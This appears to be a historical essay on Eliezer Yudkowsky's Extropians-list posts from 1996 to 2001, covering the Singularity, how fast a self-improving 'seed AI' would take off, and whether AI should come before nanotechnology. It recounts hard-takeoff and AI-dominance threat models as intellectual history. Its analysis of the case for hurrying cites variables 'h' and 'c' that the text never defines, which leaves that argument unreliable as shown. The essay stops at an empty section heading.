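# Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Extropians mailing list, 1996 to 2001

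## The Extropians list and Yudkowsky's arrival in 1996

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence who has spent much of his career warning that machines smarter than people could wipe out humanity. But he started out urging people to create superhuman intelligence as soon as they could. He began making this case in November 1996, when he was 17, to the readers of an email forum called the Extropians list. Some of them raised serious objections over the next few years.

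The list belonged to the Extropy Institute, an organisation of transhumanists, who hold that humans should use technology to exceed their biological limits. Its president, the philosopher Max More, set out the group's outlook in *The Extropian Principles* (1996). He defined extropy as a measure of "intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity, and growth", and extropianism as the philosophy that seeks to increase it. More named five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Spontaneous order was mostly about economics. More favoured orders that grow out of voluntary exchange, above all the free market, and denied that any group of experts could understand and control a whole society. Optimism, for him, meant acting to solve our problems, and he rejected waiting for God, the state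 or extraterrestrials to solve them as a form of faith. Both views would conflict with those of Yudkowsky, a newcomer who placed his hopes in a mind far wiser than any human.

### How the list worked

According to More's *Re: History/archive of list* (1996), the programmer Perry Metzger started the list and soon handed it over. In *Re: The Extropian Principles* (1996), Hal Finney remembered joining in August 1991. The list was private for years. Greg Burch's *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures* (1998) recalls that members of the institute and other paying subscribers wrote to people they mostly knew off the list. Then the institute dropped the fee, strangers joined, and from July 1996 anyone could read the posts in a public archive. Yudkowsky's announcement came four months later.

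Subscribers sent email to one address, and software copied it to everyone on the list. Replies also went to the whole list by default. People usually quoted a line or two of the message they were answering and replied underneath, so arguments proceeded point by point in a "thread" of messages under one subject line. David McFadzean, in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe* (1996), reposted the welcome message that he and More sent to new subscribers. The message banned insults and, in keeping with the list's politics, set out a private legal code, with the list administrator as judge and an adjudicator for appeals. It also warned that the list was not a place to debate the basics. Newcomers who defended socialised medicine or a natural death at sixty could expect to be refuted and then ignored.

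Traffic on the Extropians list rose and fell. Timothy May, a founder of the Cypherpunks list on cryptography and privacy, recalled in *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists* (1996) that for most of 1993 the Extropians had more posts than even the Cypherpunks. The managers tried ratings for posters and quotas on posts, but May thought these remedies were worse than the problem. By late May 1994, the *Extropians List Statistics 5/23* (1994) show only 24 messages from 21 people, about three a day. The public list was much busier. A post of 24 December 1996, The Low Willow's *META: Ye Olde Liste*, is number 4620 in an archive that began on 25 July, or roughly thirty messages a day. The index *Extropians By Subject* lists 1,633 messages for August 2000, on subjects including telomeres, gun laws, copyright, genetically modified rice and whether nanotechnology could come before AI. The membership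 was small, with 328 subscribers in March 2000 according to the subject line of Charlie Stross's *Re: META: 328 subscribers* (2000).

The few hundred people on the list were an unusual group, though. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026) lists notable members including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, Julian Assange, and Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo, whose work on digital money contributed to Bitcoin. The roster covers the list's entire history, and being on it doesn't mean that a person posted often.

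### The Singularity and the technologies around it

The idea that brought Yudkowsky to the list came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge predicted that technology would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, an event he called the Singularity. These entities would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. Human models of the future would fail at that point, because the minds driving events would no longer be human. Vinge saw four possible routes to the Singularity: AI programs, large computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

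Vinge called a human-level mind that ran a million times faster "weakly superhuman". He thought strong superhumanity would be a difference in kind, and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He also thought that if the Singularity was possible at all, competition made it unstoppable. He counted human extinction among the possible outcomes, and would have been more comfortable watching from a thousand years away.

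Three other technologies come up in nearly every argument on the list. The Extropians used "nanotechnology" in the engineer Eric Drexler's sense, to mean machines that build things molecule by molecule. The central device is the "assembler", which could make copies of itself as well as other goods. Assemblers could create enormous wealth, but they could also cause the "gray goo" disaster, in which runaway copies consume the planet.

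Uploading means copying a human mind into a computer. More's *Principles* present it as a long-term way of conquering death, but list members also saw it as a way to reach superhuman intelligence, since an uploaded mind could run faster than a brain and might revise itself.

Intelligence amplification, or IA, means making existing people smarter through drugs, surgery, brain implants or better software. Vinge thought it was probably much easier than AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He had hoped to conclude that it was also clearly safer, but he couldn't, because enhanced humans would keep the deadly competitiveness that evolution had bred into them.

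### Two web pages

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), Yudkowsky recalled taking Vinge's *True Names* out of the library and reading a sentence about the point where extrapolation breaks down. His first thought was that Vinge was right, and his second was that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. This recollection was polished for an essay, but it fits with what he wrote in November 1996, when he traced his first encounter with the idea to Vinge's note on an early short story.

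A few months after the library book, on 18 November 1996, he posted *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, announcing two web pages "of interest to all humans on the planet Earth (in my humble opinion)".

In "Staring Into the Singularity", Yudkowsky argued that beings smarter than humans are utterly incomprehensible to us, so there is no point in discussing life after the Singularity. He quoted part of his argument in *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996), a post of 3 December. He proposed that smartness is the measure of what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. Each mind has a stock of basic concepts, its "semantic primitives", and builds larger structures out of them. If a mind had enough computing power to take in at a glance any structure that we must laboriously assemble, our finished theories would become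 its primitives. Everything we could have invented would be obvious to it, and it would start building from there. Yudkowsky called this step a "Perceptual Transcend" and thought that one such step would be a Singularity for all practical purposes.

He was answering a subscriber who signed as Damien R. Sullivan and posted as Twirlip of Greymist, a name that echoes a character in Vinge's fiction. Twirlip suspected that intelligence might level off at some universal point. The idea came from computer science. A universal Turing machine, given enough time and memory, can carry out any computation that any other computer can, so perhaps a mind past a certain threshold can in principle understand whatever any other mind can. Yudkowsky replied that the equivalence was practically irrelevant if a human brain would need billions of years to work through what the other mind saw at once. That seems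 right, but it makes the incomprehensibility a matter of time and capacity, which is a weaker claim than the announcement had made. He also admitted that it was an open question whether qualitatively new kinds of thought would appear.

The announcement stated "Algernon's Law" as "Any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The law is named after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*. The reasoning survives in a later version, *Algernon's Law* (1996, revised 1999), where the wording has changed to "simple major enhancement". The argument is that the easy mutations have already occurred during evolution. If one of them had greatly increased intelligence without a drawback, we would all carry it by now, so any simple change that greatly increases intelligence must have side effects that leave its bearer with fewer descendants.

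Yudkowsky treated this as a rule for engineers to get around. A change that hurts the spread of genes need not hurt the person, and a designer can combine several changes that are each harmful alone, which evolution would need eons to do. His own scheme, "Specialization", was to stimulate the part of the brain that produces a particular emotion. This should call up a particular mental ability, which should then draw resources away from other abilities. The evolutionary argument is a sensible guide to where to expect trade-offs. The scheme rested on a guess that specific emotions evolved to invoke specific abilities, and he supported it with what he called tentative correlations and rationalisations. The page then discusses wires in the brains of chimpanzees and then of children.

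From the first page he drew a practical conclusion, which he called the Interim Meaning of Life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He argued in *Re: Singularity-worship* that we pursue most goals for the sake of other goals, and that the chain ends in drives that evolution or upbringing gave us without any justification. The Meaning of Life would be a goal that justified itself. He could not find one, so he thought the sensible interim goal was to create a mind that could. This argument is in obvious tension with the thesis of incomprehensibility, since someone who can know nothing about life after the Singularity can hardly know that it will be worth reaching. Finney had pointed out this problem three days earlier.

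### The form letter

Yudkowsky was impatient with discussion that didn't lead to action. On 28 November he wrote to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine. In the copy he posted, *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* (1996), he complained that the Extropians had debated approaching this person but nobody had done it. He then proposed that the list draft a form letter to introduce outsiders to the Singularity, and suggested the title "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough." He wanted the letter to leave out Extropian culture because he thought a smaller idea would spread faster.

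Yudkowsky gave a reason for each point of his fifteen-point outline in *Re: Extropian Form Letter* (1996). The letter would open with computers that double in power every two "subjective" years, meaning years as experienced by the ever-faster minds designing them, because this was the easiest argument to understand. A doomsday faction would then catch the reader's attention with a possible threat, and an uploading faction would calm the reader down ("We don't want federal bans on nanotech"). He included nanotechnology because it could show the end of human society, which other arguments could only assert. He kept gray goo partly because the reader had a right to know about it and partly because a threat to the planet gets people's attention. The letter would close by telling the reader that history was about to end.

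Finney went through the outline's claims in the same thread. He thought AI within three decades was very uncertain, because AI researchers had promised breakthroughs since the 1950s and delivered almost nothing. He argued that uploading needed advances in many fields at once, and that the research might put conscious beings through something horrible. On nanotechnology, he said it was very hard to build an assembler without already having one. An assembler would contain millions of atoms, and he asked how much progress there had been since researchers spelled out "IBM" with single atoms a few years before.

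He also doubted that "Singularity" had one meaning. Some on the list took it to be a literally infinite rate of progress, others a horizon past which earlier people could not understand events. He suggested that we are already living in a Singularity in the second sense, since people from a few thousand years ago could not understand most of what we do. If minds ran ten times faster, progress would look ten times faster by the clock but no faster to the minds themselves. As for the Meaning of Life, he thought people might have more meaningful lives after the Singularity, but "maybe not! We really can't know."

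Yudkowsky replied within an hour and a half that he and everyone else were already familiar with all of that, and that the job was to package an idea so that it would "infect a majority of the human race ASAP!" His only firm hint about timing was that the changes might well come before the turn of the century, which they did not. His approach also conflicted with the list's welcome message, which included a passage by Finney explaining that the list was not there to gain converts.

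Twirlip replied before one in the morning. Yudkowsky had asked for the idea of the Singularity without the "cult phenomenon" of Extropianism, but Twirlip thought the strong version of the Singularity was the more cultish of the two. Twirlip wrote that the doubling of computer power was the easiest argument to grasp but also the easiest to doubt, and that not everyone on the list accepted that intelligence amplification had happened even once, let alone that it would feed on itself. Twirlip asked how peasants in Bangladesh would respond if the audience was a majority of the human race. Twirlip also disagreed with Finney, arguing that a child from the distant past, raised today, would understand our world perfectly well, and asked whether the Singularity was supposed to baffle even people who grew up after it.

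The one adviser who pleased Yudkowsky discussed persuasion. This person found the talk of an "end" repulsive and recommended "new beginnings". In his post of 1 December, Yudkowsky accepted that, along with the advice to keep bodiless uploading out of sight. The adviser also said that people want to be at the helm and not under a juggernaut. Yudkowsky believed that the Singularity would take the helm out of human hands, and he knew this would sound bad. He saw no way round the objection "without just plain lying", though he would try to phrase it nicely.

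### What survives

In *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?* (1996), More confirmed that no archive existed for the list's first five years, although he had almost all the old posts on floppy disks and hoped that volunteers would collect permissions to publish them. His messages from August 1996 show that the list, which had always been private, was public by then. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012) put the end of the private period at 1998, but Wei Dai, who had made a mirror of the archive, pointed out in a comment that it also held posts from 1996 and 1997.

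Several partial copies of the list's archive exist. Some have lost email addresses and links, so one copy of the 18 November announcement no longer shows where the two pages were. Message dates can be wrong, and the folder for August 2000 contains messages stamped anywhere from July 1996 to February 2036. Some posts, such as the one giving the advice about "new beginnings", are known through replies, which may quote only the parts their writers wanted to answer.

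The web pages are the least reliable evidence of Yudkowsky's early views, because he kept rewriting them. A commenter on *Timeline of Major Eliezer Yudkowsky Publications* could find no version of "Staring Into the Singularity" older than one Yudkowsky updated in 2000. By September 1998 he was saying that he had got large chunks of the essay wrong. The passages he quoted on the list in December 1996 are therefore better evidence of what he thought at 17 than the current version of the essay.

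The posts have become easier to read in bulk. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* introduced a searchable archive in 2026. It covers about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, sorted by thread, author and topic. The archive's maker later added the list's successor.

After 1996, Hanson, More and the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg disputed how fast a self-improving intelligence would grow. Others, including a subscriber called den Otter, argued with Yudkowsky over whether AI should come before nanotechnology and uploading, and over what morals such a mind would have. A third dispute, over what people should do, led Yudkowsky to start his own list and help found an institute.

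## How fast would a self-improving AI grow? Yudkowsky against Hanson, More and Sandberg

Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. To try to fix this, he invited 34 people in 1998 to comment on Vinge's version of it, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. They included the physicist Freeman Dyson, the economist Hal Varian and I. J. Good, a statistician who had written about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Thirteen sent comments, including More and Yudkowsky, and Vinge replied. Anyone could then join a debate on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September.

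The debate wandered anyway. On 16 September Vinge reduced his concept to two claims. He said that superhuman intelligence was plausible and that it would bring kinds of progress harder for people to understand than past advances. He treated speed as a separate matter. There might be a "hard takeoff", an abrupt passage from roughly human to far superhuman intelligence, or a gradual "soft takeoff", or no Singularity at all. Vinge would have bet on a very hard takeoff, but he did not argue for it. Hanson gave up ("O.K. Uncle") and complained that Vinge would not defend his dramatic opinions about speed. Yudkowsky was happy to argue for his own views on the subject.

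### More's doubt and the seed AI

More was sure that human-level AI would arrive, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow at once. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists had not yet used it to make anyone much smarter. A mind that merely ran faster would still have to wait for experimental results, and would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies. He thought that big improvements might take years, decades or even centuries, and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

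Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised. He began listing the properties of an AI that would affect the answer, then realised that the list needed its own page. He announced the page, "Coding a Transhuman AI", on 7 September in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (1998), calling it a 210K "tome" that was about half complete. It was about the "seed AI", his term for an AI built to understand and rewrite its own design. One of its alternative titles was "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps". People on the mailing list used "Power", a word from Vinge's fiction, to mean a vastly superhuman intelligence.

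He answered More an hour later in *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), using extracts from a longer page, *Singularity Analysis* (1998), which he subtitled "A Series of Educated Guesses". In his model, a program's intelligence depends on its power, meaning raw computing power, and its efficiency, meaning how much intelligence it gets out of a given amount of power. This creates a feedback loop, because a more intelligent program is better at optimising its own code, which makes it more efficient and so more intelligent again.

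The next day Yudkowsky argued that a loop like this can't run at a gentle pace. Either each gain in intelligence brings enough extra efficiency to sustain the next gain, or it doesn't. Suppose one unit of improvement makes a further r units possible, and each of those does the same. The total is then 1 + r + r² + r³ + … If r is 0.5, the total comes to 2 and the AI stalls, but if r is 1.1, the total grows without limit. So Yudkowsky expected "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". But his argument assumes that r stays on one side of 1 for long. If r drifts downwards as the AI uses up the easy improvements, growth tails off smoothly.

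Yudkowsky guessed that the main bottleneck would be architecture. An AI might polish its code for a long time before it understood its own overall design, but once it did, "it will go all the way". He expected the rise to start below human level and pass it quickly. He thought an AI with every human ability would already be well beyond us, because it would also have a computer's speed at routine work. He did not accept More's cognitive scientists as a precedent, because the human brain cannot rewrite its own design. He did concede to More that all humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might be a coincidence or might mark a point where every mind gets stuck.

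Yudkowsky's main example starts from bad programming. Because nobody knows how the brain works, the first seed AI might be so inefficient that it needs a hundred times the brain's computing power just to be crude and barely conscious. If the brain's power is 1 unit, the AI has 100. Once it learns to use its hardware as efficiently as the brain does, its old level of thought needs only 1 unit, which leaves 99 for further thinking. Yudkowsky expected that by the time it was using all 99, it would have found more savings and be able to design nanotechnology to build more hardware. Clumsy programmers would therefore produce a sharper rise than skilled ones. If the programmers could get human-level performance from a tenth of the brain's power, the AI would have no such reserve and might stay at human level for years, with ten as his upper limit.

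The arithmetic is correct, but the example assumes the hundredfold gain in efficiency, which is most of what More doubted. It also assumes that spare computing power would improve the quality of the AI's thoughts and not just their number.

### The Moore's law series

Hanson wanted numbers, and the closest thing he could find was in "Staring Into the Singularity". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes its starting assumption: "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work." If AIs as good as human engineers take over the work, the first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next two subjective years take one calendar year, and the doublings after that take six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to 4, so an infinite number of doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers credits the argument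 to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who made it in 1985. He adds that physical limits would stop the doublings, though perhaps at speeds far beyond human thought.

On 18 September Hanson asked what the doubling time was supposed to depend on. If it depended on the thinking power of all humanity, hardware should have been improving faster and faster as the population grew. The population had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time had not shortened to match. If it depended on the effort put into hardware research, he didn't believe that it had shortened in proportion to the number of researchers, though he had no figures and asked for some. He also didn't expect that twice as many researchers next year would halve it. Damien Sullivan, the subscriber who had posted as Twirlip in 1996, pointed out that part of the loop already existed, since engineers used each generation of chips to design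 the next, and that the result was exponential growth. He didn't see why the next step should be explosive.

Yudkowsky replied the same afternoon that the series was only an illustration of positive feedback. He found it implausible as an actual scenario, because nothing guaranteed that the doublings would continue or that AIs would have the same abilities as human engineers. He still thought it pessimistic, since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought.

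This was candid of him, but it left the case for explosive growth without its only calculation. Hanson's question also applies to any replacement for the series, because anyone who argues from feedback has to say how much faster research goes when the researchers improve.

Yudkowsky instead relied on confidence in his own ability. He wrote that he believed in the Singularity "because I, personally, think I can do it", and added that others might be able to do it too. Given computing power equal to a human brain and "the assistance of a Manhattan Project", he thought he could have a transhuman AI running within five years, and that the Singularity would come between an hour and a year later. With substantially less computing power, he thought he would need ten years. He never received support on the scale of a Manhattan Project, so the forecast went untested.

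### Hanson's case

Hanson did not rule out explosive growth. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (June 1998), he noted that consumption per person had been doubling about every 35 years and computing power about every two, and asked what it would take for the economy to grow as fast as computing. A new technology would have to raise the return on the worst project that anyone still invests in, which means improving almost every kind of capital at once. Most inventions fall far short of this. Even generating electricity for almost nothing would make little difference at first, because most of what customers pay is for delivery.

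His model does allow an explosion, though. The return on investment, A, is

A = (p − a·n) / (i − a·s)

where p is the rate at which people discount the future, a is their aversion to risk, n is population growth, s is the share of capital that goes into making more capital, and i is the fraction of the return that the investor gets to keep. For 1995 Hanson used p = 3%, a = 1, n = 1.4%, s = 0.34 and a somewhat arbitrary i = 0.5. This gives 1.6% divided by 0.16, or 10% a year. If s rose to 0.49 and nothing else changed, the return would be 160%. By his estimates s had climbed from 13% of i in 1750 to 68% in 1995, and at that pace it would get near 100% around 2150.

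Hanson thought growth might explode in about a century and a half, from the combined effect of all new technologies, and doubted that any single one could do it much sooner. Human-level AI challenges that doubt because it could do almost any kind of work, and so comes much closer than electricity to the breadth he required. He accepted part of this in his comment on Vinge, where he expected spurts of growth once uploading removed the biological limits on how fast "human" capital can reproduce.

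Hanson's reply to Yudkowsky's model was about AI research itself. Yudkowsky had described the history of the field as a few big wins in "a vast wasteland of useless failures". His examples included neural networks and EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb. In *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), Hanson answered that if half a dozen insights explained most of the progress, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He thought this was plainly false, so the field must depend on many small insights that take years to learn. Lenat had concluded from EURISKO that researchers had already found most of the big wins. His next project, CYC, set out to collect huge numbers of small pieces of knowledge. The one-page test is clever, but it proves less than Hanson wanted. Newton's laws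 were a very big win and fit on a page, but nobody becomes an engineer by reading them.

The two also disagreed about whether the past was any guide. Hanson thought humans had been improving their own intelligence for a long time, mostly through many small gains spread across society, and that they tended to use up the easy ones first. Yudkowsky said that this was evolution optimising humans, "A" being optimised by "B", whereas a seed AI would be "C" optimising "C". In the same post he cited the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, as a sign that progress comes in leaps. Hanson answered two days later that cultures choose what to teach their children, so they are as self-enhancing as anyone could like. He also wrote that history shows jumps in growth rates but not in levels. The Cro-Magnons did not become a hundred times more numerous in a few years. If a population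 that used to double every ten thousand years starts doubling every thousand, its growth rate has jumped tenfold, but nobody alive at the time would notice much. Hanson agreed that growth rates might jump again, but he thought this was a long way from "AI gods in a few weeks".

Hanson asked which growth processes Yudkowsky would accept as relevant, and suggested cities, corporations, scientific progress, AI research and several others. "None, of course," Yudkowsky answered on 17 September. He said he had written "Coding a Transhuman AI" and did not need to reason from analogies. He also rejected the analogies that favoured him, and called the argument from Moore's law "specious". That left him with only a half-finished design for a program that nobody had built. He said his theory was advanced enough to disprove other people's scenarios but not to prove his own. His rejection of analogies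 is hard to reconcile with his posts from the week before, which used the Cro-Magnons, the printing press and the history of AI as evidence.

Yudkowsky did state his hypothesis in one sentence, saying that transhuman intelligence would go very quickly from about five times human intelligence to billions of times. The next day, in a second post titled *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), Hanson asked what "times human" meant, since computers were already that much faster than people at arithmetic. He proposed measuring intelligence by the income a thinker could earn from solving real problems, and the speed of change by economic growth. Anyone who rejected these measures, he said, needed to suggest others and make terms like "short time" and "rapidly" precise. Income is a flawed measure, because a program that anyone can copy for free may earn very little however clever it is, and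 one that hasn't left the laboratory earns nothing. But Yudkowsky had no other measure, and without one it's difficult to say what he was predicting.

### Sandberg on brains, skills and search

The dispute came up again in January 1999, after a subscriber, Billy Brown, predicted that computers would match the brain's power several years before anyone wrote a human-level AI. He argued that the first AI to improve itself without getting stuck would therefore have plenty of hardware available, and would become superintelligent in days at most. Sandberg thought this sounded like Hollywood. In *Re: Paths to Uploading* (1999), he listed the assumptions behind it and asked, among other things, why it should take days and not milliseconds or centuries. Yudkowsky replied that he expected milliseconds, and only wrote "hours or days" because people would take milliseconds for hyperbole. He also said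 that centuries were "equally plausible" if there was a bottleneck. The two timescales differ by a factor of about a trillion, so his model put almost no limits on the timing.

Yudkowsky argued that people would get smarter if we could add neurons to the brain and integrate them. Sandberg, answering as a neuroscientist, thought this was funny. He said that the number of neurons limits how much information a brain can hold, but the structure of the connections is what makes us smart, and that by saying "integrate" Yudkowsky had skipped the entire problem of connecting the new neurons correctly. He also pointed out that if software is so hard that it arrives years after the hardware, as in Brown's scenario, then an AI that sets out to improve its own software has a very hard problem to solve.

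Yudkowsky and Sandberg also disagreed about how a newborn superintelligence would know how to do anything. Yudkowsky asked Sandberg to imagine going back a hundred thousand years, and how long it would take him to out-invent hunters who had used spears all their lives. "Skill is a poor substitute for smartness," he wrote. Sandberg said it was the other way round. He argued that a time traveller would rely on things he already knew, like the existence of steam engines, and would still struggle to build one. He wondered whether Yudkowsky, with his superior intellect, would find more food on a desert island than a stupid survivalist. Yudkowsky also suggested that the AI could look things up on the Internet. This has held up well, since today's language models got much of their knowledge from text found there. It also suggests that Sandberg was right about how much depends on knowledge.

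Sandberg expected other AIs to keep a fast-growing one under control. Yudkowsky answered, "In a supersaturated solution, the first crystal wins." Sandberg replied that in a solution full of small crystals, none can grow. Which metaphor fits depends on how fast an AI would grow, which is what the two were arguing about. A rival that is a week behind doesn't matter if an AI needs only milliseconds to become superintelligent, but if it needs years, it will have rivals throughout.

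Two years later Sandberg tried to put the problem in mathematical terms. A discussion of *Colossus*, a film about a defence computer that improves itself, prompted his post *Re: Singularity optimization* (2001). A program P generates possible successors P(1), P(2), P(3) and so on. A function V estimates how good each one is, and the system adopts the best:

P_new = argmax_i V(P(i))

The speed of growth depends on how V varies from one program to the next. In most mathematically possible cases it varies at random, and then no search method does better on average than any other. Sandberg granted that useful programs are probably arranged in a way that makes them easier to find. But there are 2ⁿ programs n bits long, so a system that could only search by trial and error would need twice as long for every extra bit. He guessed that intelligence would grow like "the logarithm of time or worse".

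Yudkowsky replied that neither evolution nor human intelligence would be possible in a world that random, yet both exist. If improvement were logarithmic, evolution would have made most of its progress in the first million years. He thought that blind evolution had progressed at a steady pace or faster, so a mind that improved itself should progress exponentially. "Differential equations don't get any simpler than that," he wrote, meaning that intelligence I follows a straight line if it grows at a constant rate, dI/dt = c, and an exponential if it grows in proportion to itself, dI/dt = cI.

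The reply about randomness is good, and Sandberg accepted that the real world is regular enough for intelligence to be useful. The differential equation is less convincing, because it leaves out how hard the work is. If each improvement gets harder in proportion to the intelligence already reached, the two effects cancel out and growth is linear again. Hanson had made a similar point in 1998, when he observed that computers had made engineers "smarter" for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because their design tasks had got harder too.

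Sandberg still objected to what he called "transcendence in a box". He argued that an AI alone with its code can't deduce facts it doesn't have, and that getting them from the outside world is slow. Yudkowsky thought the exact shape of the curve hardly mattered, because improvements we already knew how to make, such as uploaded people adding neurons or an AI moving to a nanotechnological computer, would be "more than enough to qualify for a Singularity". Sandberg doubted it. More complex software might cancel out even a millionfold increase in speed, and an uploaded dog "will remain a dog even after a billion subjective years". He did believe in open-ended improvement. He theorised that human knowledge grows exponentially because it is the sum of a huge number of small efforts, each of which levels off, with an occasional breakthrough that opens up new areas. On this view, Yudkowsky was right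 about breakthroughs, but finding them takes a civilisation.

### The argument since 2001

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the debate in 2008, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published it as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", roughly how much more intelligent a mind becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself. This is close to r in his 1998 model, which depended on r but included no estimate of it.

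The main points of disagreement have not changed much. They are whether AI needs a few insights or a great many, whether past growth is evidence about AI, and what to measure. Yudkowsky and Hanson can each claim some support on the first. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, were on Yudkowsky's list of big wins. But they became so capable by absorbing an enormous amount of knowledge, much as Hanson and Lenat would have expected, except that they learned it from data instead of having people type it in.

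Yudkowsky cared most about AI that improves AI. To test his model, someone would have to estimate r, which means finding out how much an AI speeds up research by doing part of it, and how much that helps the next AI. Knowing the AI's share of the work would not be enough, because that share doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

Economic growth, Hanson's measure, has not exploded so far, and the world economy still grows by a few per cent a year. This doesn't strongly favour either man, because Hanson expected the economy to take a long time to absorb even a very broad technology, while Yudkowsky expected a bottleneck, during which growth would look ordinary, and then a sudden rise.

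## Should superhuman AI come first, and would it be good to people?

By 1999, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology within about fifteen years. He thought it would lead to "nanowar", the list's word for a war fought with self-copying machines, and that nobody would survive. He was in a hurry to see superhuman AI built because he thought it might prevent this if it came first. Several people on the list thought the AI was a bigger danger than the one he was trying to avoid.

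### How nanotechnology became the reason to hurry

Before he made this argument, Yudkowsky predicted in a letter of 28 November 1996 about nanotechnology that "the era of merely human intelligences would be long gone" before nanotechnology became familiar. He put the Singularity at about 2025. He assumed that the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second and that computers of the day performed 10¹², a gap of about 17 doublings. Those doublings would take 25 years at eighteen months each, and his series of ever-faster doublings adds three more years.

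Four days later Yudkowsky wrote that people should work first on making humans smarter, then on nanotechnology, faster computers and AI. He put AI last because he doubted that an unenhanced human could design one. He thought enhancement might take only two years, and he already feared that nanotechnology "will turn the Earth into gray goo".

By September 1998 Yudkowsky had changed his mind about the order. Den Otter wanted to upload and augment humans gradually and leave AI alone, and Yudkowsky told him this was "too damn slow". He now thought enhancing brains would take at least a decade, because it had to start in infancy. He also expected the first enhanced people to build an AI anyway, since designing a new mind is easier than untangling an evolved one.

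In *Major Technologies*, posted on 5 January 1999, Yudkowsky predicted that the first uses of nanotechnology would be "entirely destructive". Researchers at the nanotechnology company Zyvex or the Foresight Institute would naively publish their work, and someone would use it to reduce the Earth to goo. The same machines could build a computer powerful enough for a seed AI, but programmers would need months to get the AI working on it, and he didn't think the world would have that long. His main hope was to finish the AI first, through an open-source project on the scale of Linux. He also suggested that nanotechnologists work in groups of three, take the best available truth tests and, ideally, keep their equipment on the Moon next to a nuclear weapon.

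Yudkowsky thought uploading would come too late to help. In June 1999 he called it an order of magnitude harder than writing a mind from scratch, and dated it to "2040 CRNS". His post's glossary expands CRNS as "Current-Rate No-Singularity time", meaning the date a technology would arrive if progress kept to its current pace and no superhuman intelligence sped it up.

A month later he used the same scale to argue against den Otter's plan to upload everyone in a project at the same time. He wrote that if ordinary people had to wait until 2060, someone would have to prevent nanowar for 45 years, stop Yudkowsky himself from writing an AI for 40, and keep dictators from uploading themselves for 20. The table combines these dates with the estimates he gave in March 1999.

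| | Yudkowsky's 1999 estimate | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's chance of survival | 30% at most | Humanity has survived so far |
| Nanotechnology | 2015 CRNS | Nobody has built an assembler |
| Nanowar | Before 2015, and 2003 at the earliest | None |
| Transhuman AI | 2020 CRNS | AI outdoes most people at much intellectual work, but there is no Power |
| Uploading | 2040 CRNS | Not yet due |
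| Uploading for ordinary people | 2060 CRNS | Not yet due |

On these dates, AI would arrive at least five years after more destructive technologies, so someone had to speed it up. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set a target of 2010 but preferred 2005. He described 2010 as the probable deadline for developing AI before those technologies, but did not think AI was most likely to arrive that year.

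Yudkowsky's case for hurrying is stronger than it may look. Suppose nanowar has a 10% chance of destroying everyone in a given year. Waiting a year then cuts humanity's chances by a tenth, so it only helps if the extra year of work makes a superhuman AI sufficiently more likely to treat people well. If that likelihood started at 50%, it would have to rise to about 56%. Yudkowsky didn't think work could raise it much. He had told den Otter in September 1998 that what happens in a Singularity depends far more on outside factors than on how it starts. If he was right, each year of delay lowered humanity's chances.

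But he was wrong about h. His 30% estimate depended on an early nanowar, and 2015 passed without a nanowar or the technology to fight one. AI is now far ahead of nanotechnology. Without the threat of an early nanowar, even a small improvement in c would have been worth waiting for. Humanity's survival alone doesn't refute the estimate, since events with a 30% chance often happen.

Three days after Yudkowsky announced his web pages, Tim Freeman, who had read them but did not follow the list, questioned the hurry. Yudkowsky copied their emails to the list in *Interim purpose* (1996). Freeman thought that the aim should be to maximize the probability of reaching the Singularity, and that any suffering in the meantime was small compared with what everyone would lose if it never came. He pointed out that nobody knew how to build a stable transhuman, let alone a stable society of them.

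Yudkowsky answered that the fastest path was also the most probable one. If the Singularity didn't happen by 2035, he said, it would never happen, because the world wouldn't last. About a stable society, he said, "Just don't worry." Freeman's criterion was better because it allows that haste might lower the odds. Yudkowsky could equate the fastest path with the most probable one only by assuming that being late was the one serious mistake.

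### Would the Powers be ethical?

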